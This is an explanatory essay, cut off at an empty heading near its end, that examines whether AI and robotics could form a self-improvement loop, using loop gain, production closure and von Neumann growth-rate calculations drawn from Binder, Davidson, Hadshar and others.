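# Whether robotics and AI will form a self-improvement loop, and how it would differ from ordinary productivity growth

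## What is being claimed, and what counts as a self-improvement loop?

A self-improvement loop is a process whose output helps improve or expand the process itself. In debates about robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers AI systems that research better AI systems, and robots that build more robots and the factories, power plants and computer chips that robots and AI need. If these activities reinforced one another strongly enough, production and technology could grow faster than in any economy so far. Otherwise, robots and AI could still make work more productive, as tractors, electric motors and computers did, while growth stayed within the range of the past century.

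Ordinary productivity growth would fill factories with robots, make computing cheaper and raise output per worker, and so would a self-improvement loop. To tell them apart, we need to state exactly what advocates claim and define a loop in a way that excludes ordinary progress.

### The claim and its versions

The oldest version of the claim comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which now means a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. His argument gives good reason to think that a loop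 would exist, but much less reason to think that it would be strong, since each better machine may also face a harder design problem than its predecessor did. The argument also covers only design, and a design for a better computer is no use until someone makes the chips.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. No single robot would have to copy itself, because many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, could together make every machine in the set. Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. One reason is that physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, and data on how people do them is costly to gather. Another is that a company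 that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas millions of robots would take years to build. Once under way, though, the industrial explosion would supply AI with more energy and computing power.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill hold that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, even if the physical loop is slower. One possible reason is that the loop can run without any improvement in technology, as in the version described by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no additional new technologies and no AI that makes itself smarter. A firm that doubled its machines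 today would find nobody to staff them, but in Binder's economy it would build the workers too. He calculates that output could then double roughly every year. Binder writes that current systems are not close to the kind of AI he assumes, and his calculation is not a forecast of when, or whether, it will arrive.

The heads of companies that make robots state the claim more loosely. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, stated it in full in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (5 February 2026). He told John Collison, who interviewed him with Dwarkesh Patel, that humanoid robots will improve through three exponential trends multiplied together: digital intelligence, the capability of AI chips, and mechanical dexterity. "But then the robot can start making the robots", he added, and he called the result "a recursive multiplicative exponential".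 Only robots making robots is a loop. If three quantities grow by 20%, 30% and 40% a year, their product grows by a steady 118% a year, which is fast but involves no feedback. Musk was more cautious about the near term, expecting production to start off "agonizingly slow". He guessed that the third version of Tesla's Optimus robot could do 10–20% of the human work in a Tesla factory, perhaps more, and said that Tesla's workforce would grow.

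Other companies have included the idea in their plans. The humanoid maker Figure announced in *BotQ* that its robots "will be used in our manufacturing process to build other humanoid robots" within the year. The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025) covered the announcement on 20 March 2025. Bernt Bornich, the founder of 1X, has the same aim, but Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026) reported on 1 May 2026 that the firm's new factory was not yet using its Neo humanoids to build more Neos. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, described a software version in October 2026. According to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, he expects AI models to take over more of the planning and repeated testing that robotics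 engineers now do by hand, though people will still assess the robots' performance.

Many economists expect far less. Binder's own series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, cites Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add a few percentage points at best. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links", tasks that production cannot do without, will limit any explosion.

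### Productivity, growth and doubling times

Productivity is output per unit of input. The most familiar measure, labour productivity, is output per hour of work. It rises whenever a firm gives its workers more machines, even if the machines are no better. Economists therefore also calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, while hours of work grow by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 4%. Economists weight each input by its share of national income. If 60% goes to labour and 40% to capital, the extra hours account for 0.6 percentage points of growth and the extra capital for 1.6. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth, which may come from better technology, better management or measurement error.

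Better machines already play a large part in ordinary growth. In a draft whose numbers they call preliminary, Jones and Tonetti find that improvements in the productivity of capital have been the main source of total factor productivity growth in the United States. Within individual tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving work from people to machines, whose productivity grows faster. So neither the improvement of machines nor their replacement of workers as they improve is evidence of a new loop.

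TFP can also mislead in the other direction. In Binder's economy, technology doesn't change, and all the growth comes from building more machines. An economist who measured that capital correctly could find that output doubled every year with no TFP growth.

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. Its doubling time is then constant, and for modest rates it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, which gives 35 years at 2% a year and 10 years at 7%. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. Nothing physical can follow that path to its end, so the mathematics can describe at most a limited period of history. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues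 made this point as a joke in 1960. They fitted a line to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected an infinite population in 2026, as Open Philanthropy (the former name of Binder's employer) recounts. In the meantime, women in most of the world began to have fewer children as living standards rose, which ended the feedback from a richer economy to faster population growth.

### Three conditions for a loop

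Almost every industry uses some of its own products. Steelworks are built with steel, and engineers use computers to design computers. Three conditions distinguish a self-improvement loop from these ordinary cases.

*The output is an input to the process's own improvement or expansion.* A factory does not meet this condition just by using robots. *Jensen Huang says all companies will have a secondary 'AI factory'* (Confino, 2025) quotes the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who in April 2025 described the modern factory as "a robot orchestrating a whole bunch of robots inside". He was describing automation. If the factory makes lawn mowers, it does not meet the condition, because lawn mowers do not improve or expand the factory. The answer can also depend on which output one counts. 1X sells the Neo as a household robot that folds laundry, and folded laundry does not help to improve or build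 robots. But 1X also analyses data that its robots collect, and says that making its own parts allows it to turn the data into updates quickly, so the data could meet the condition.

*Removing the output would slow progress.* Figure plans to have humanoids carry parts between the stations of its assembly line, and says this would let it avoid conveyor systems, which it considers bulky and inflexible. If conveyors would do the job nearly as well, Figure would need somewhat more money and floor space without the humanoids, but its next robot would hardly be delayed. So a video of a humanoid helping to build another humanoid is weak evidence of a loop unless we also know what the company would have used instead, and how much slower or more expensive that would have been.

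*The loop gain is large enough to matter.* Loop gain is how much further improvement each unit of improvement causes after one trip round the loop. If AI improves by 10% and the gain is 0.5, the better AI speeds up research enough to bring another 5%, which brings another 2.5%, and so on. These improvements add up to 20%, or a little over 21% with compounding. In general, the simple sum for a first improvement *x* and a gain *k* below 1 is *x*/(1 − *k*). At a gain of 0.1, the 10% becomes 11%, which is barely noticeable. At 0.8 it becomes 50%, and at 0.9 it becomes 100%. At a gain of 1, each trip adds another 10% indefinitely.

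The formula is very sensitive when the gain is near 1. An error of 0.1 in the estimated gain hardly matters if the true value is 0.2, but if the true value is 0.9, the same error could make the estimate imply anything from fivefold amplification to endless growth. These estimates are rough, so two careful people can easily read the same data and expect quite different futures.

Gain also doesn't measure how long each cycle takes. A loop with a gain of 1 transforms an industry within a few years if each cycle takes a month, but might look like normal growth if each cycle takes ten years. Davidson and MacAskill can therefore consider the case for the loop stronger in physical industry, even though Davidson and Hadshar expect that loop to turn more slowly.

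### Five patterns of growth

With these definitions, five cases cover most of the ways robots and AI could affect output. The table shows an index that starts at 100 and rises by 10% in the first period. In cases with a loop, a period is one trip round it.

| Case | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off rise in level | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Steady growth from outside effort | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
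| Weak loop, gain 0.5 | 100 | 110 | 116 | 118 | 120 | 121 |
| Compounding loop, gain 1 | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Accelerating loop, gain 1.5 | 100 | 110 | 127 | 155 | 207 | 312 |

A factory that adopts a better layout gets a one-off rise in output, which then stays at the new level. Steady growth needs a continuing supply of improvements from outside the process, such as engineers who find another 10% in every period. A weak loop amplifies an outside improvement and then fades. A compounding loop keeps growing without further outside improvements. Binder's economy is the clearest example, since a stock of machines that has grown by a tenth can build a tenth more in the next round, and with fixed technology the percentage growth rate stays constant. (The tenth is only illustrative, as his machines grow far faster than 10% a year.) In an accelerating loop, the technology also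 improves as production expands, so the growth rate rises. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots became twice as easy to make, the growth rate of the robot population would double, so a robot industry that lowers its own costs as it expands has a shrinking doubling time, at least until it meets physical limits.

Steady growth and the compounding loop have identical rows, so no analysis of the output figures alone could tell them apart, however long the series. If the engineers stopped working, steady growth would stop but the compounding loop would continue. Taking the robots out of the robot factories would stop the loop, while the engineers would still find their 10%.

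The weak loop is even harder to detect, because in practice outside effort never stops. Suppose that human researchers improve a technology by 2% a year and the technology feeds back into its own development with a gain of 0.5. It will eventually improve at a steady rate of about 4% a year, just as it would if the researchers were more productive and there were no loop. This may well have been true of computers for decades.

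The gain can also change over time. It may rise as machines take over steps that used to depend on people, and it may fall as the easy improvements run out. A loop with a gain well below 1 today could therefore compound later, and a burst of acceleration could fade. Only an accelerating loop produces a distinctive pattern in the output figures, a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, though a series of outside improvements could produce the same pattern for a few years.

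### A tenfold gain without a loop

The hardest case for the definition comes from two advocates, Davidson and Hadshar, who divide the industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labor, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. The first stage needs no new robots. People wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and the AI follows their movements and advises them in real time. It also redesigns the processes of whole factories and coordinates large projects as they unfold. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come before full automation because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities.

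They estimate the effect by multiplying three factors. Studies of differences within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double output per worker. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might bring another factor of three. Office workers whose thinking is no longer in demand would move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers. The product is twelve, which they round to "about 10X".

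The number could easily be wrong. Multiplying the factors assumes that they do not overlap, but a well-run firm is presumably productive in part because it already gets more out of each worker. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and machines before they could produce twice as much. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about the size of each gain. If they are right and the change takes ten years, output would grow by about 26% a year over that decade, doubling every three years, which would look like the explosion itself to anyone living through it.

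The gain would still be a one-off, and the estimate is labelled as such. AI advice would bring people up to, or somewhat beyond, the level of today's best workers and firms, and human bodies can only work so efficiently. Some of the extra output might go into data centres, and so into AI that gives better advice. But that advice would help a workforce with less left to gain, so any loop gain would shrink towards zero as workers approached their ceiling, and growth would stop.

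The stage could still set off a real loop. An economy ten times larger would have far more capacity to build robots, and the recordings of millions of people at work might supply some of the data on physical tasks that robot makers now lack. Whether a loop followed would depend on whether the robots could build more robots. The decade of 26% growth would be poor evidence either way about whether a loop would follow.

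## Which steps would have to feed back into one another?

For the loop to close, better AI would have to make robots more capable, the robots would have to build factories, power stations and chip plants, and the extra computing power would have to make AI better. Experiments and sales could also feed back into better AI. The table lists six links and the delay in each with present methods.

| Link | What it passes on | Main delay |
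|---|---|---|
| AI improves robot control | Control software | Up to a few months to train a model, plus the time to collect data |
| AI improves the design of robots and factories | Designs | Building and testing prototypes |
| Robots build robots and factories | Machines and buildings | About six months to two years per factory |
| Robots build chip plants, power supply and data centres | Computing power | Years for a chip plant |
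| Robots run experiments and gather data | Recordings and test results | As long as the experiment takes |
| Sales pay for all of these | Money | Short, but whatever the money buys arrives with the delays above |

### From better AI to more robots and back

Better control software can reach every suitable robot already in service, so the link from AI to robot control could work quickly. Binder argues that control is what robots have lacked. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. People began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s and later used them for surgery, so machines can do skilled physical work under competent control. Such work is not necessarily cheap, and Binder notes that remote control paid only where a person could not be present. The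 link would fail if AI could not learn dexterous control from the available data, or if robots under its control worked so slowly that people remained cheaper.

AI could also redesign the robots and the factories around them. Today's tools have handles and triggers because people use them, and Binder points out that a robot arm could carry the tool directly, without needing fingers to grip it. Better design can make robots easier to control, but somebody still has to build the new part, test it and change the production line. Suppose a project takes three months of design and nine months of building and testing. If AI halves the design time and changes nothing else, the project takes ten and a half months instead of twelve.

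Construction causes most of the delay when robots build robots and factories. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* most factories take one to two years, and specialised equipment can take over a year to arrive. Converting existing factories could shorten the wait at first. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests that the world's car factories could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year instead of 90 million cars. Suppliers would have to provide enough motors, sensors and chips to match. Binder expects machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, to run short early on. Forethought also warns that one kind of equipment could hold back the whole expansion if its cost fell more slowly than the rest and nothing could replace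 it.

Robots that build chip plants, power stations and data centres would give AI more computing power. A shortage of electricity could break this link even if chips were plentiful. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity. If that amount doubled every year, the increase in the eighth year alone would exceed all the electricity the world generates today. For the loop to close, the extra computing power would also have to keep improving AI, or at least let companies run more copies of it usefully. Otherwise the robots would only have built a larger computing industry.

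Robots can help AI without building anything, by running experiments and recording the results. 80,000 Hours expects AI scientists to make fast progress in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, and to run into limits elsewhere because they cannot act on the physical world. Robots would remove some of those limits. A thousand robots can run a thousand tests at once, but they cannot shorten a six-month test of how a bearing wears. The feedback from robots to AI would also be weak if an AI system learned little from the thousandth recording of a task that it had not learned from the first hundred.

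Sales pay for the other links in the loop. In a conference paper on a lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) described how robots that help make robots lower their cost, people find more uses for the cheaper robots, and the extra demand pays for more automation. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to chips. If a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do a knowledge worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and its owner could spend the difference on more chips. 80,000 Hours sees signs that this is already happening, since the leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But computing power and revenue would also rise together if better algorithms brought in the customers while investors paid for the chips, and by October 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised about $94 billion in total.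 Showing that sales sustain the expansion would require evidence that the companies could not have bought the same chips without those sales.

The sales link breaks when the next chip or robot earns less than it costs. 80,000 Hours notes that households stop buying electric lights once every room has one. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that automated factories could keep doubling without consumers, for example if their owners were in an arms race. That is physically possible, but growth would then depend on what a few owners wanted to build.

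### Three loops that run at different speeds

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, each of which leads to better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software, using existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run more chip factories.

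The main delay in the software loop is training a leading AI model, which takes roughly three months. Adjusting a finished model takes much less time. The chip technology loop takes many months. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. A better ASML machine takes even longer to have an effect, because engineers must first build it and install it in a factory. The chip production loop takes years because a new chip factory takes years to build.

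These differences matter a great deal when improvements compound. Suppose each round of software research takes three months and improves AI by 5%, while a new chip factory takes three years to build. The software loop would run twelve times before the factory opened, improving AI by about 80% if later improvements were no harder to find than earlier ones.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in the same order, with software first. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff at work and generate the data needed to automate it. Chip research is mostly thinking too, but its tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not develop AI. Researchers also have to test chip technology in the physical world, so an AI system gets slower feedback on its work. Chip production, which includes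 physical work from mining to assembling delicate machines, comes last.

Slow progress in robotics is another reason to expect the physical loop to lag. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. It guesses that robot technology doubles every one to four years. The ranges overlap, so this is weaker evidence for a lag than the difference between training a model and building a factory.

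Davidson and colleagues argue that a loop need not run at the speed of its slowest part, for two reasons. They expect the fast parts to be automated first and to produce AI that can shorten the slow ones, and they think the slowest parts, such as physical experiments and basic materials science, contribute only a small share of progress. The first reason assumes that AI can greatly shorten construction and testing. It may shorten the wait for permits or parts, but concrete still needs time to set. The second reason is more convincing for language models, which learn mostly from text, than for robots, for which physical data is scarce.

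The loops could also reinforce one another. If easy software improvements ran out, better chips might make new kinds of software worthwhile. Chips and robots could therefore still drive a later explosion after a software loop faded, though Davidson and colleagues expect it to be less sudden.

### Closure and the parts that come from outside

Robots that build robots still need steel, electricity, chips and machine tools. Closure is the share of a production system's inputs, by value, that the system makes itself. Much of the early work concerned factories on the Moon, where every part the factory couldn't make would have to come from Earth by rocket. Engineers usually measured closure by mass instead, because mass determines the cost of a launch. Freitas and Zachary cite studies of space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90–96%. The remainder, sometimes called "vitamin parts",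 might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

On Earth, value is usually the more useful measure. Suppose a group of robot factories and the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply them uses $100 million of inputs a year. If the group makes $95 million of those inputs itself and buys the other $5 million from outside, its closure is 95%. Each dollar of outside input then supports $20 of output, if we value output at the cost of its inputs. In general, if closure is *c*, each dollar of outside input supports 1/(1 − *c*) dollars of output.

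| Closure | Outside input per 100 units of output | Output per unit of outside input |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from outside inputs |

The last few per cent of closure matter most. Raising closure from 50% to 60% raises output per unit of outside input only from 2 to 2.5, whereas raising it from 95% to 99% raises output from 20 to 100. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the same arithmetic for a proposal to make solar cells on the Moon, in which rockets would have to carry one twenty-fifth as much material at 96% closure. Binder applies the arithmetic to labour. He calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

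A twentyfold increase is large but limited. If the robot factories double their output every year from the initial $100 million and closure stays at 95%, they will need $5 million of outside inputs in the first year and over $5 billion ten years later. To keep the bill at $5 million, they would have to halve the outside share every year, reaching about 99.995% closure after ten years. If closure stays at 95% and the supply of outside inputs grows by only 3% a year, the factories' output will eventually grow by only 3% a year too. Binder expects people to work out how to automate the last tasks by the time production has grown twentyfold, so his answer depends on closure continuing to rise as the economy expands.

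*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that starts with machines too simple to copy themselves, with each generation building a more capable one. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon, and the next three make 95%, 99% and 100%. In the fastest version, Earth launches a total of 41 tonnes of equipment. If the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass launched from Earth has to grow exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades even tiny chips become too expensive to send. The model is a rough spreadsheet that assumes the necessary robots will exist, so it is poor evidence that such an industry is feasible. But if any industry grows exponentially and imports a fixed share of what it needs, its imports must grow exponentially too.

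### How a small share can hide an essential part

Closure by value can make a system look almost self-sufficient when it is not. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and contains $600 of chips, the only part its makers cannot produce. Closure is 98%, and the formula gives 50 units of output for each unit from outside. But if the chip supplier can provide chips for only a thousand robots a year, the factories can make only that many, however much steel and robot labour they have.

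Prices may not show the problem until it is too late. If a shortage raised the price of the chips from $600 to $30,000, the outside share would rise from 2% to just over 50%, and closure would fall to just under half, even though nothing inside the factories had changed. High closure at today's prices therefore shows that the missing parts are cheap now, but not that anyone could supply many more of them.

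To assess closure, Freitas and Zachary ask whether the system can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. They also require it to provide its own energy and control its own processes. A factory that made every component but relied on people to direct the work would still depend on an outside input.

Adding a machine to make a missing part can create new gaps, because that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a system has 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines needed to make each kind add an average of half a new kind. The designers must add 500 kinds, then 250 more for the machines that make those, and so on, with the total approaching 2,000. If the average were 0.9, the total would approach 10,000. At one or more, it would grow without limit. Sharing makes closure possible, because one lathe can make parts for many machines, including other lathes.

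A small system does better to import microchips, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment, according to an engineer quoted by Freitas and Merkle. A large economy can spread the cost of that equipment over billions of chips. When to bring chipmaking inside the system therefore depends on the system's size, and an early robot industry could sensibly leave it outside even if full closure is the eventual goal.

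### A network that copies itself

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a self-copying machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts, checks them against instructions on a tape, joins them into a duplicate and copies the tape for the new machine. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out that somebody has to supply those parts, which are already quite complicated. In the extreme case, a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot has "reproduced" itself, but only trivially. A humanoid that assembles another humanoid from purchased motors and chips has done much more, but the suppliers still did most of the copying.

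Even a factory that makes all the parts of its product may not be able to copy itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* defines full closure as making every component of the factory and all the tools needed to make those components. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own operations and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in car parts, but a car plant also needs presses, furnaces and machine tools.

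The factories of the United States, taken together, can make more factories. Freitas and Merkle quote this as a counterexample to an objection sceptics sometimes raise, that an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars can make an assembly line. A car plant is only one part of an economy, and the example shows that a large industrial network can reproduce its equipment. It leaves open whether machines could do all the work, because the factories have relied on human workers, whom they do not produce.

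Metzger and colleagues describe a lunar industry in which a single laboratory could print chips for every other site. Because no site would need a complete set of machines, they avoid the word "self-replicator" and compare industry to an ecosystem in which each species depends on many others. Specialisation makes production cheaper, but it can also make a few sites indispensable.

### How one weak link can stop the loop

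The strength of a link in a simple chain is the percentage improvement at its end for each 1% improvement at its start, and the loop gain is the product of these strengths. Suppose AI improves robots, robots build more factories, the factories add computing power, and computing power improves AI. If the strengths of these four links are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the gain is about 1.15 and the loop sustains itself. If a shortage of chipmaking equipment cuts the strength of the third link from 1 to 0.1, the gain drops to about 0.12. Doubling the strength of each of the other three links would then raise the gain to only 0.92, and the effect would still die out.

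Robots could become cheaper and more dexterous every year and take over more of the work in robot factories, while computing power grew no faster than before. People disagree about whether chip production would be the limiting step, and the question came up in the comments on Binder's series. The product rule applies to any step or input that has no substitute, whether it is a chemical, a machine tool or a task that only people can do.

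A broken link does less harm when there is another route. The software loop needs no robots, so it could continue on existing chips even if every humanoid factory closed. Robot factories could also expand even if AI stopped improving, as they do in Binder's economy, as long as they could get enough chips to run the additional robots.

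## If machines did all the work, how fast could they copy themselves?

Without better AI, the speed at which robot factories could expand would depend on how much each factory produced in a year, how much of that output was reinvested, and how much equipment production required. Von Neumann, who imagined the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast a whole economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The fastest such rate possible with given production methods is called the von Neumann growth rate.

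### An economy with one product

Suppose an economy uses general-purpose machines to make only more of the same machines. Machines worth $80 produce $100 of new ones a year. Half of these go back into production as parts, which leaves $50. Each year 8% of the original $80 wears out, so replacements take another $6.40. The remaining $43.60 adds to the stock, which grows at a rate of 43.6/80, or 0.545 a year.

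In general, let *a* be the share of output used up as inputs, *b* the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. The growth rate is then

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

In the example, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.08, so *g* is 0.5/0.8 − 0.08 = 0.545. New machines start work at once and help build the next ones, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*, or about 1.3 years. After one year the stock is 72% larger.

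Of the three numbers, *b* usually matters most. Halving the capital needed for the same output would raise *g* to 1.17, and the stock would double in about seven months. If the machines never wore out, *g* would rise only to 0.625. The formula has no term for workers, so it suits Binder's economy but not today's.

### From one product to 398 industries

With several industries, growth also depends on how machines are divided among them. Suppose that for each dollar of yearly output, machine makers need $1 of machines and 50 cents of steel, while steelworks need $2 of machines. Making $100 of machines a year then takes $100 of machines at the machine makers, plus another $100 at the steelworks to produce the $50 of steel they use. Ignoring wear, the $100 of new machines increases the total stock of $200 by half in a year, so *g* is 0.5. An economy that started with twice as much steelmaking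 capacity as it needed would leave the surplus idle and send new machines to the machine makers until their capacity caught up.

For hundreds of industries, the three numbers become three tables. *A* lists what each industry uses up of every other industry's product per dollar of its own output, *B* lists the capital it holds, and *D* lists the capital that wears out each year. If *x* is the list of all industries' outputs, steady growth requires

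*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

so that output exactly covers inputs, replacements and new capital. Only one value of *g* allows every industry to have positive output, and that value is the von Neumann growth rate. The matching *x* gives the mix of industries that can sustain it.

Most of these numbers come from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. For the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder took the 2017 US tables, which cover 398 industries, and added official data on equipment, depreciation and how intensively plants run. He also counted the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private firms rely on, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He calculates that with free labour and plants running as they do now, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years.

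An economy growing this fast would devote much more of its output to construction and machinery. When Binder includes the cost of robots and computing, construction rises from under 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17%. He also repeated the free-labour calculation, using coarser data, for 18 countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers distorted, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. So the result isn't peculiar to American industry, though these are all rich economies with similar factories.

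### What each constraint costs

Labour from robots and computers would be cheap, but not free. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and does the work of about four full-time employees. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would earn back its cost in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and would replace about 130 workers if matching a human brain takes a thousand trillion operations a second.

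An economy full of robots that pay for themselves in six weeks still takes about a year to double, because robots are a small part of what it has to build. In the mix of output that grows fastest, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. The doubling time depends mainly on the buildings, machine tools, metals and power supply that the robots work with.

The table gives Binder's annual growth rates as he adds constraints one at a time. "Round the clock" means what the US Census Bureau calls emergency operation, which still allows for maintenance and tool changes.

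| Constraint added | Plants run as now | Plants run round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

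With operating hours held constant, costs, mining and lags cut growth by about a quarter to a third, even before people consume anything. The first figure, 0.61, is close to the 0.59 that remains after these constraints only because the second figure is for plants that have switched to round-the-clock operation, which offsets most of the loss.

*Resources.* Metals slow growth very little in these calculations. Copper is probably the tightest of the bulk metals, since the average ore now contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much capital in an economy five times as large as today's. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the conductors would be bulkier. Oil is a more serious problem, because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable. He estimates that the rest could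 support building little more than a second capital stock of today's size.

Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on this scale would do enormous damage to the climate. With robots, computing and round-the-clock operation, but no lags, an economy running on present fuels would grow at 0.79 a year. It would grow at 0.50 on nuclear power, and at 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage at the costs projected for 2030. The 0.70 in the table is close to Binder's result for solar panels without storage, which cannot run a grid at night. So 0.59 looks optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, and Binder expects its doubling time to be closer to two years than one.

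*Construction lags.* A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing more steel and machinery. At today's interest rates, waiting costs a few per cent a year, but in an economy that doubles every ten months, a two-year wait means missing more than two doublings. The table uses average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders commit materials gradually, Binder takes the average wait to be about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a building that takes a year. If the average wait for structures were two years, the growth rate after robot and computing costs would fall from 0.75 to 0.48, which would still allow a doubling in under a year and a half.

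*Consumption.* The last row depends on how much people choose to save, which a table of production methods doesn't show. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. His essay gives a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That corresponds to a maximum rate of about 0.8 a year. At a maximum rate of 0.59, an economy reinvesting the same share would double about every 28 months.

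### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States makes many consumer goods and services but relatively few machine tools, so in the second part of the series Binder calculated the fastest route from the present mix to the right one without letting consumption fall below today's level. The calculation used 71 broader industries to keep the problem manageable.

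Machinery and metals start small and double their output within months. Electricity grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and new power stations require a lot of capital. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy. Assuming construction lags and a plausible savings rate, electricity output takes about four to five years to double. Binder estimates that the second doubling takes only another two years, because by then the economy is close to the mix of industries that grows fastest. Over the same few years, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units.

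Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of today's capital is homes, shops, offices and hospitals, which people are using and which would make poor factories.

The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect, because the robot sector soon grows mostly by reinvesting its own output. In a simplified version with a single growing robot sector, total output would double in about five years if investors put in 13% of national income each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

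Binder's route assumes a planner who sends every machine where it will help growth most, and robots that work well from the first day. Real investors would misjudge where some machines are most useful, and builders would have to learn to use robots on construction sites. He accepts that this start-up period could add time, though factories may also become more automated before his assumed starting point, which would save time. Binder also expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction crews. For a while, more people might even work in factories.

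### Changing how things are made

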